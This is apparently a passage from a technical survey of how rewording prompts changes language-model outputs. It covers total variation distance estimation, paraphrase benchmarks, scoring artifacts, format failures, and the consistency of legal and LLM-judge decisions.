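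Consistency is 1 − TV(p, q), where p and q are the distributions for two texts of the same class, each averaged over rewordings. This averaging can completely hide the effect of wording. Suppose half the rewordings lead the model to put both texts in class A and the other half lead it to put both in class B. The two averages are then identical, so consistency is 1, even though the distance between rewordings from different halves is also 1. Errica and colleagues meant consistency to help with debugging. When sensitivity is high, high consistency suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout a class, so the prompt is the natural thing to fix. Low consistency may mean that the problem is the model.

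### Long replies and three kinds of access

Counting complete replies doesn't work when no two are alike. If only complete texts are sampled, the number of samples needed even to decide whether two distributions are identical can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Price and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that models write one token at a time. In their basic query, they give the model a prompt and the beginning of a reply, and ask what comes next.

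With exact probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely any given reply is under each distribution. TV is then an average over replies y drawn from P:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right)\right].$$

In the benefits example, only "approve" is more likely under P, and it contributes 1 − 0.55/0.70 = 0.214. It comes up 70% of the time, so the average is 0.15. Each reply contributes a number between 0 and 1, so the precision depends on how many replies the tester draws, not on their length. About 600 replies bring the error below 0.05 with 90% probability. If each reply is 500 tokens long, generating all 600 and scoring them under both distributions takes about 900,000 queries.

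The number of queries needed depends heavily on what a query returns. In the table, n is the length of the reply in tokens, a is the permitted error, K is the largest number of tokens that can come next at any step, and σ is the typical relative error in a returned probability. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| A query returns | Queries that suffice | Queries that any method needs |
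|---|---|---|
| One randomly drawn next token | n²K/a² | nK/a² |
| Exact probabilities for the next token | n/a² | n/a² |
| Probabilities with random errors | (n + n²σ²)/a² | (n + nσ²)/a² |

For 500 tokens and K = 20, the upper bound for random tokens is 10,000 times the bound for exact probabilities. The best earlier method for random tokens used a number of queries proportional to n³/a⁵ and to the size of the whole vocabulary. In an artificial example with a known distance, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries with random tokens as with exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. On a real model, even 250,000 random draws per reply recovered only a small part of the distance, because many replies contain a token with a probability below one in a thousand.

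#### Why repeated queries help

The small random errors in a served model's token probabilities accumulate over a reply. If each token's probability has an independent relative error of 2%, the error in the log probability of a 500-token reply is about 0.02 × √500 ≈ 0.45. The estimated distance between two identical distributions would then be about 0.24 instead of 0.

If the tester asks for each probability 100 times and averages the answers, the errors shrink by a factor of ten and the apparent distance falls to about 0.025. A real difference remains after averaging because it is present in every repetition.

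Price and colleagues showed this with different routines for one step of a model's computation. Single queries gave deviations of nearly the same size for two pairs of routines. With more repetitions, the estimated distance for one pair settled at a positive value, while the estimate for the other kept falling, as it did when they compared a routine with itself. The two names in that second pair turned out to refer to the same routine.

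Repetition takes a lot of computation, so the method also combines many replies scored with few repetitions and a few replies scored with many. The second group corrects the bias in the first. On one set of real data, this reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to about 1.3 compared with the best fixed number of repetitions.

### One model on two prompts

Price and colleagues don't test paraphrases, but their proofs hold for any two distributions that produce text one token at a time, so P can be a model's replies to an original prompt and Q the same model's replies to a paraphrase. The procedure would then be:

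1. Generate a few hundred replies under each wording.
2. Place every reply after both prompts, make the model follow it token by token, and record the probability of each token. Repeat this and average if the server is noisy.
3. Multiply the token probabilities to get P(y) and Q(y), and average |P(y) − Q(y)| / (P(y) + Q(y)) over all the replies.

Repeating the comparison with the original prompt on both sides gives the noise floor. The tester must be able to force a chosen reply on the model, which is easiest when the model runs on the tester's own machines.

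Several of their warnings also apply here. Scoring has to follow the same computational path as generation. When they scored whole texts with the servers' built-in function, it gave zero probability to 37% of the replies that one of the two servers had just generated. A report also has to state the rule for cutting off unlikely tokens. The distance between the servers was 0.86 when each sampled from the 5 most likely tokens, 0.59 with 20 and 0.45 with 100. Changing only the batch size used for scoring moved one estimate from 0.586 to 0.363.

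In the appendix on prompts, the distance between the two servers ranged from 0.37 for a coding task to 0.59 for a story. The model was more confident in its next token when writing code, where the chosen token had an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in the story. At equal confidence, the servers disagreed by about the same amount on both. Price and colleagues treat confidence as only a suggestive explanation for the difference, since the comparison rests on two prompts. These figures measure distance between servers rather than between prompts, but they indicate that a noise floor measured on one prompt may not hold for another.

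This procedure measures the distance over exact text. For decisions, it is better to generate replies, sort them into categories and count.

### Grouping free text by meaning

When replies have no fixed categories, a tester can compare how similar they are. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a method called Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis, and listed the rephrasing of questions among its uses. It works in four steps:

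1. Collect k replies to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. Calculate the similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt, and of every pair made up of one reply to each prompt.
3. Measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two collections of similarity scores.
4. Find a p-value with a permutation test.

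The first version of the method wrongly treated the similarity scores as interchangeable, even though scores that involve the same reply are related. The later version, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, shuffles the replies themselves and recalculates the scores each time, which makes the test valid.

The divergence is hard to interpret without the p-value. In the experiment that placed roles in front of a medical prompt, GPT-4's divergence for the four medical professions was between 0.20 and 0.25, and none of the results was significant, so much of a divergence that size can come from noise. The p-values and divergences also depended on which program produced the embeddings.

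The method can also miss a real change. Suppose half of the replies to the original prompt recommend surgery and half recommend waiting, while all replies to the paraphrase recommend surgery. The TV between the recommendations is 0.5. But a reply to the original prompt agrees with another reply to the original about half the time, and with a reply to the paraphrase about half the time. If similarity depends only on the recommendation, the two collections of scores are almost identical and the divergence is close to zero. Exchanging the prompts exposes the change, because two replies to the paraphrase always agree, so a tester should run the comparison in both directions.

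Sorting the replies into groups with the same meaning gives a TV directly. An LLM judge can do the sorting, but its mistakes affect the result in different ways:

- Mistakes that are equally common under both wordings hide part of the distance. If the judge mislabels 10% of approvals and 10% of denials, true approval rates of 0.70 and 0.55 become 0.66 and 0.54, and the distance falls from 0.15 to 0.12.
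- Mistakes that depend on the style of the reply can create a distance. Suppose the assistant approves 70% of claims under both wordings but answers an informal message informally. If the judge misses 2% of approvals in formal letters and 12% in informal ones, it reports a distance of 0.07 between identical decisions.
- Groups that are too narrow turn differences of phrasing into differences of meaning, and they raise the noise floor by increasing the number of outputs. Groups that are too broad can hide a change that matters to the user.

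The judge should sort all the replies together without knowing which prompt produced them. A permutation test then remains a valid test of whether the two wordings lead to the same distribution of replies. But hiding the prompt doesn't remove the second kind of mistake, because the replies in that example differ in style. People can detect this mistake by labelling a sample of replies from each wording and comparing the judge's error rates on the two samples.

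### When a tester wants to blame one particular change

Many studies change a single detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and treat any change in the answers as an effect of that detail. *Compared to What?* argues that this inference is unreliable, because changing the gender also changes the wording, and any change in wording may affect a model's answers.

The paper's main example uses 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and isn't statistically significant.

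A fair baseline should alter about as much text as the change under study. *Compared to What?* therefore has an LLM paraphrase each prompt until the share of altered tokens is within half a percentage point of the target, for up to 50 attempts. It then compares the two effects case by case. With TV as the measure, if x is the original prompt, x′ the version with the swapped gender and x″ the matched paraphrase, the quantity to average is

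$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid x')\big)-\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid x'')\big).$$

The paper uses Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence in this role and finds that they detect effects much better than flip rates. When it applied such baselines to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical prompts, 5 of 120 tests were significant, compared with about six expected by chance alone at a 5% threshold.

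Equal distances don't prove that gender is irrelevant. TV doesn't measure direction, so a paraphrase that shifts answers in all directions could have the same distance as a gender swap that always shifts them the same way. The paper therefore also estimates the direction of the shift. It found a clear gender bias when a model had to match short biographies with occupations, so a paraphrase baseline does not explain every effect.

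In a test of paraphrase robustness, the 14.1% is the result of interest rather than the baseline, and it should be compared with the result of rerunning the unchanged questions.

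## How much do answers vary when there is a known correct answer?

When a question has a known correct answer, rewording it usually changes a model's overall accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it changes the result on many more individual questions. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024), the first large test, suggested much bigger changes in accuracy. In one task, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% and lowered Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%.

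Rankings of models also changed with the wording. In 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of equivalent instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Chance alone would make the most discordant pair disagree strongly, because each task had about 200 rewordings, which form some 20,000 pairs, and each rewording ran on only 100 examples. Most of these tasks also marked answers by exact string matching, which the paper calls "somewhat strict". Later studies have used newer models and looked at single questions as well as averages.

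### What accuracy hides

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, using between 152 and 1,129 questions from each set. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. The models answered with deterministic decoding.

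In the table, the mismatch rate is the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer across all wordings. The last column is the share of questions where at least two wordings led to different results.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate | Any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.09% | 15.05% |
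| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.90% | 7.69% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 9.72% | 11.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.9% | 80.0% | 10.64% | 28.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 49.2% | 52.4% | 21.97% | 31.82% |

A change in accuracy gives a lower bound on the average total variation distance (TV). For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, accuracy falls by 4.9 points, so the average TV between the original wording and one drawn at random from its set is at least 0.049. The average may be higher, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The last column gives an upper bound of about 0.28. With deterministic output, each distance is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 on questions where all the wordings agree. The worst-case distance is 1 for the other 28% of questions. These distances compare only "correct" with "incorrect", and they would be the same or larger if two different wrong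 numbers counted as different outputs.

Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes a model's answers. On MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both with the original wording and with the majority answer over all wordings. Yet the two sets of answers disagreed on 9.72% of the questions, so rewording must have changed about 4.9% of the answers from right to wrong and another 4.9% from wrong to right.

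On the factual questions, the mismatch rate also counts switches between a wrong answer and no answer, because Faghih and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen 3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.83% on SimpleQA, but it answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly and 0.6% by majority vote. Switches to or from a correct answer can therefore account for at most 1.7 of the 21.83 points. In the remaining cases, at least 20% of all questions, the model gave a wrong answer under one wording and no answer under the other. These switches matter to users, since a false answer can mislead them and "I don't know" would not, but the model wasn't correct under either wording.

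Some of the measured instability may come from the test. Human annotators agreed that the paraphrase asked exactly the same thing as the original in 92–98% of the pairs they checked, so a few percent of the paraphrases may be faulty. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, while majority-vote accuracy fell much less for most of them. Either a small number of faulty paraphrases or real sensitivity to an occasional awkward wording would produce this pattern. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking with several judges left their conclusions unchanged. Variation between reruns of the served GPT models may also have contributed to the instability.

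A larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), used almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered every wording. Each model's recorded answer was the option number to which it gave the highest probability. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For these questions the worst-case TV between the recorded answers is 1, although the underlying probabilities may have moved very little, as with the borderline benefits claim at temperature 0.

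Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. Lunardi and colleagues counted a model as scoring lower if its original score was above the middle half of its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of wordings. Each mixture has thousands of questions, so those scores are close together and even a small drop counts.

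Lunardi and colleagues checked their paraphrases less rigorously than Faghih and colleagues did. They told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is risky for a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" They also told it to complete sentence fragments, although in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the task is to choose how a passage continues. They point out that models were 54% accurate on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, but the scores would also match if both paraphrases had lost the same amount of meaning.

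### Paraphrases, typing errors and padding

Many reports of "prompt sensitivity" combine paraphrases with other changes to the text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of change separately, using eight models and eight benchmarks, and shows how much the kind of change matters. Word-level changes included typing errors, deleted words and extra spaces. Padding put characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

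The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrase | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 |
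| Qwen 3 4B | 1.18 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.01 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 |

The drop of up to about 21% reported in the abstract is weak evidence of how much paraphrase matters, because the largest drop in the table comes from padding. For every model except GPT-5, seven of the eight tested, the most damaging paraphrase lowered the score by 1.2 points or less.

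Romanou and colleagues give two possible reasons why paraphrases did so little harm. Models may be more robust to them, or GPT-4o may have rewritten the questions in more standard language that is easier to process. If the second reason is right, results from machine-written paraphrases would overstate how robust models are to the wording of real users. The table reports accuracy, which can stay nearly the same even when many answers change, as happened with GPT-4o on MATH-500.

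They also split the variation in correctness into two parts. Let p be the share of a question's versions that a model answers correctly. The average of p(1 − p) over the questions is the part due to changes in the prompt, and the rest comes from some questions being harder than others. The two parts add up to a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy. The brittleness score is the first part divided by this total.

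The score can be converted into a rate of disagreement. Two versions drawn at random differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average disagreement is

$$2\times\text{brittleness}\times a(1-a).$$

For a model with 70% accuracy and a brittleness of one half, this comes to 2 × 0.5 × 0.21, or 21% of questions. Most of the open-weight models had a brittleness of roughly one half, and the commercial ones had more than a quarter. But the versions include typing errors and padding as well as paraphrases. Each version was also run only once, so the score includes variation between reruns.

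The same caution applies to rankings. A single change of any kind altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, and padding with quotation marks or line breaks reshuffled them most. Lunardi and colleagues, who used only paraphrases, found that rankings barely changed, with Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones) above 0.9 on every benchmark. Part of this stability comes from the choice of models. Their average accuracies ran from 24% to 87%, so a shift of a few points could not move most of them past their neighbours. A high τ is less reassuring for a buyer choosing between two models with nearly equal scores.

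### Does the instability come from the scoring?

A model may give the right answer under every wording and still lose marks because the scoring software fails to recognise it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared the usual automatic scoring with an LLM judge that read each reply alongside the correct answer.

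For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer instead of letting the model reply in its own words. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under this method ranged across templates from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

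Rankings also became more stable, though how much depends on which models are included. For the four open models that Hua and colleagues scored both ways, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Their higher figure for GPQA, 0.90, includes three commercial models scored only with the judge. On mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. Rule-based scoring can therefore work well if it accepts the different forms a correct answer can take.

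*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related weakness in log-likelihood scoring, which is that the result depends on how the answer options are worded. It proposes scoring several paraphrases of each option and keeping the best score. For four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, standard scores on the English and Spanish versions of ARC-Challenge differed by 3.0 to 7.3 points, and the new method reduced these gaps. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points, so a fair test has to treat all the options alike.

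Hua and colleagues conclude that the reported sensitivity may be due more to scoring methods than to any weakness in the models. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but their human check shows that individual answers still change. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions for which the replies were either all correct or all incorrect.

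| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues read these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But the remaining 27% of questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one template. Rigid scoring can't be the cause, because people marked the answers. The models always took the most probable token, so the worst-case TV for these questions is 1. This agrees well with the results of Faghih and colleagues: average accuracy is fairly stable, while a substantial minority of single answers is not. (The templates also varied how the options were labelled and how the model should respond, so the 27% is not purely an effect of paraphrase.)

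### When a change of format is a real failure

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied a similar problem but attributed it to the model. They found that models often do not answer in the requested format when someone rewrites the content of a request, even at temperature 0. They tested five compact models from 2025 on 150 queries of four types. The prompts asked for a bare label or the letter of a choice, but the models answered some of the rewritten versions in conversational prose.

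Software that looks for an exact match would mark such a reply wrong even if it contained the right answer, while an LLM judge would probably mark it right. Which method is appropriate depends on who or what will use the reply. A student who asks for the capital of Australia loses nothing if the reply is "The capital is Canberra" instead of "Canberra", but a program that expects one word may stop working.

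In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The prompt asked for JSON, a text format that programs can read, containing the category, a short quotation from the item and a list of three telling phrases. They wrote one base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each three times at temperature 0.2.

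Five of the eight models produced readable JSON at fairly steady rates, and a sixth was unreliable even with the base prompt. The other two reacted strongly to particular paraphrases:

| Model | Prompt | Readable JSON | Same category as with the base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 98.6% | – |
| | Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| | Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| | Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |
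| Llama 3 8B | Base | 94.7% | – |
| | Paraphrase 1 | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| | Paraphrase 2 | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| | Paraphrase 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% |

For Qwen2.5, the first paraphrase of the base prompt lowers the share of replies that a program can read by 67.4 percentage points. Rerun variation can't explain this drop, since all three runs of the base prompt gave readable JSON for 98.4% of the items. If the recorded output is whether a program can read the reply, the average TV between the two prompts is at least 0.674. If the recorded output is the category, the recorded answers differ for only about 6% of items.

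The wording of the prompts may explain part of this, however. The base prompt and the second paraphrase say that the three phrases must form a "list". The first and third paraphrases, the two on which Qwen2.5 fails, leave that word out. In the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model responds to the first paraphrase by writing the three phrases without the brackets that mark a list. The reply is still a failure, because the prompt asked for JSON and this isn't valid JSON. But the two prompts don't state quite the same constraints, so the distance between their answers doesn't measure the effect of paraphrase alone.

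Llama 3 is a better example. The second paraphrase keeps the word "list" and the other constraints, yet the share of replies in readable JSON falls from 94.7% to 27.8%, which implies an average TV of at least 0.669. The model still chose the same category for 91.9% of the items. The paraphrase would have made little difference to a person reading the replies, but a program that files news items automatically would have lost about two thirds of them.

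Readable JSON was also a lenient standard. Even with the base prompt, at most about 15% of any model's replies contained only JSON, and at most 51% met every requirement. A developer who knows this would normally add software to repair or reject bad replies. The distance should then be measured between the outputs of the whole system, counting a rejected reply as a possible outcome.

The length of a reply can help distinguish kinds of failure. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) renamed the variables in mathematics problems, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. If a model solved the original problem but failed the renamed version, the paper counted the failure as a "collapse" when the new attempt had fewer than 200 characters or was less than a quarter as long as the original attempt. With one set of confusing names, 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures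 were collapses. In most of these failures, the model abandoned the problem instead of reasoning to a wrong answer, and a fix for one of these faults may not fix the other.

### Do larger and newer models vary less?

Within one family of models, larger ones usually change their answers less often. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found these mismatch rates:

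| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.9% |
| 4B | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 8B | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 14B | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

Higher accuracy explains much of the decline on mathematics. A model that is right 94% of the time makes few mistakes, so few of its results can switch between right and wrong. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. On GSM8K, the accuracies and mismatch rates imply a kappa between the original and majority results of about 0.63 for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest. These values are close, so the largest model's results change less mainly because it makes fewer mistakes.

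Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models, the correlation was negative (−0.51), and the researchers could not fully explain why the most consistent of these were so often wrong. The weakest models may have always chosen the same option number, which would make them perfectly robust to paraphrase but useless. In the paper's accuracy table, the six weakest models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, for example 25% on HellaSwag and 27% on OpenBookQA, as one would expect if each of them did this.

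*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) claims the opposite, that smaller models are more robust. The study gave seven models 19 scientific problems in eight versions each. It measured how similar each solution was to a reference text, not whether it was correct, and counted a response as stable if the similarity changed by less than 0.05. The smaller of two Qwen 3 models was stable in 79.6% of cases and the larger in 69.7%, a difference of 15 responses out of 152. But in the gpt-oss family, the larger model was far more stable, at 64.5% against 27.0%, although the paper's text describes it as less stable on several metrics. Each version ran only once, at temperature 0.7, so much of the variation may come from random sampling. One of the eight versions also added contrasting scenarios, which the paper acknowledges do not strictly preserve the meaning.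 These results are weak evidence for any general relation between size and robustness.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps. Faghih and colleagues found that long written reasoning made Qwen 3 models more accurate and consistent, though many answers still changed. Lunardi and colleagues had mostly older models reason five times, took the majority answer, and found that consistency fell by about 7%. Romanou and colleagues found that on prompts with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss of accuracy only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. They did not repeat this experiment with paraphrases.

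The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are from 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The most damaging kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66, a larger drop than any of the smaller open models had. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A buyer therefore can't infer robustness to paraphrase from a model's size, price or release date, and has to test the model at the settings the application will use.

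## How much do judgments and decisions vary under paraphrase?

Many decisions that people would like to influence have no correct answer to check against, such as whether a summary deserves four points or five, or which of three policies a city should adopt. A tester cannot count errors in such cases but can still measure how much a rewording changes the decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the total variation distance (TV) between two wordings is the absolute difference between their probabilities of "yes".

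### Legal questions

In 2024, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of a trampoline. He reasoned that LLMs are trained on so much everyday English that they can predict how ordinary people use a word. That year, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made a similar argument for using LLMs to interpret contracts and tested the idea on five scenarios.

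Jonathan Choi retested those five scenarios in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He had Claude 3.5 reword each one 2,000 times and recorded how a model divided its probability between the two possible answers. He concluded that the judgments were "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model".

His measure is close to TV. It is the relative probability

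$$r=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the TV distance between two wordings is the difference between their values of r. The worst-case distance over 2,000 wordings is the largest r minus the smallest, and the average distance is the mean gap between two values picked at random. For example, if r were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, the worst-case distance would be 0.6 and the average 0.2.

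The relative probability r ignores replies that don't start with "yes" or "no", and discarding these can exaggerate a change, just as discarding unreadable replies can. If a model starts with "yes" or "no" only 3% of the time, r can fall from 0.67 to 0.33 although the TV between the first-word distributions is only 0.01. A tester would have to read the full replies to find out whether the decision had changed.

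Some of Choi's rewordings may also have gone beyond paraphrase. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompting from the bench* that Claude reworded the scenario, the question and the disputed term, sometimes substantially. If a case depends on what "landscaping" means, replacing that term with "garden work" makes it a different case.

#### The same question in nine forms

Purushothama and colleagues asked about each of 138 insurance claim scenarios in nine forms, trying to keep the content fixed. The basic form was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Other forms reversed the order of the answers, inserted "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two lettered options. They tested GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, recorded the probabilities of the first token, and translated each answer into "covered" or "not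 covered".

Both judgments appeared among the nine forms in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. If the output is whichever judgment is more probable, the worst-case TV is therefore 1 in almost all of these combinations. The average distance differs much more between models. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the probability that two forms picked at random lead to different judgments.

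| Model | Scenarios with the same judgment in all nine forms | Average distance between two forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 of 138 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 138 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 7B | 0 of 138 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 138 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 of 138 | 0.55 |

Tossing a coin for every answer would give 0.50, so the smallest model did worse than chance. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would be recorded as judging "covered" in five of the nine forms and "not covered" in the other four. The smallest model split five to four in 129 of the 138 scenarios, and in the basic form it judged all 138 people to be covered, so its answers probably depended little on the scenarios.

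The nine forms therefore test logic as well as wording. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that "do you disagree" combined with "not covered" is hard for people too, and in ordinary English "yes" is an ambiguous reply to "is John not covered?" But difficult negations explain only part of the variation, since removing the four forms that most often went against the majority left five that still produced a unanimous judgment in only 33% of cases.

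GPT-4's probabilities also changed a lot. The Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between the basic and doubly negative forms averaged 0.56. Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits never exceeds TV, so the average TV is at least 0.56², or about 0.31.

Most of these models had little training beyond pretraining. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models are trained on. They also mention a follow-up by Petersen and others, which found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to such changes when it reasoned before answering, although its judgments still matched people's poorly.

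#### Hard cases and easy cases

Legal verdicts can also vary without any rewording. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 questions drawn from US appeals cases in which one of the judges had dissented. Between identical runs, the most stable model changed its verdict on 10.6% of the questions and the least stable on 50.4%. A paraphrase test on such questions therefore needs a baseline from rerunning the same prompt.

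These cases were chosen to be hard, and results may be better on easier ones. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked models to predict what it said. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. They report that differently trained models kept giving the same answer under various prompts.

High accuracy guarantees some of this agreement. If a model is 88% accurate under each of two prompts, it must be right under both in at least 76% of cases. When the parties had agreed on something unusual, the models were right only about 60% of the time, so the guaranteed overlap falls to about 20%. Agreement across prompts on ordinary contracts is therefore weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones.

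#### A reply from the makers of a classifier

In their reply to Choi, *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, Kieffaber et al. (2025) accept his result but deny that it applies to AI in general. They built a legal decision system called Arbitrus, which they describe as a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. They report that it was perfectly consistent across all prompt variants in what they call a "mini-Choi test". They also argue that consistency is the highest aim of a judge, provided that people can amend the rules the judge applies.

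The testers are evaluating their own product, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. A perfect score is also stronger evidence when more variants are tested. If a system keeps the same answer through 20 random rewordings, the 95% upper limit on its flip rate is still about 14%. After 2,000 rewordings, the limit is about 0.15%.

Rewording can also change the output of a classifier that reads ordinary text, by pushing a borderline case across the decision boundary. Restricting the output to a few categories prevents invented reasoning and makes TV easier to measure, but the models in the insurance experiment still changed their judgments even though their outputs were restricted.

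Litigants have a claim to equal treatment, and a consistent rule can be corrected once for everybody. But a consistent system can still be wrong, and people will correct it only if they notice the error. That may take years of appeals in a field where decisions can't be checked against known correct answers.

### Judges of other models' work

Developers often use an LLM judge to decide which of two systems gives better answers, so a change in the judge's instructions can affect which system they ship. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o, Kimi-K2.5 and Llama 3.3, on 12 datasets and six types of judging task, from yes/no questions about a conversation to marks out of ten. For each task they used the original prompt and four paraphrases written by Claude 3 Opus, giving 825 combinations in total.

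To check that the prompts were equivalent, annotators compared them in pairs and rated how far they required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which suggests that most pairs were close but some differed a little. The temperature was almost zero, and five runs with an unchanged prompt gave a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two sets of ratings, of 0.89.

With the wording changed, agreement fell on nearly every task:

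| What the judge rated | Kappa across wordings, average of five models | Range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer grounded in the evidence? (1–5) | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Is the answer correct? (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Is the reply interesting? (yes/no) | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
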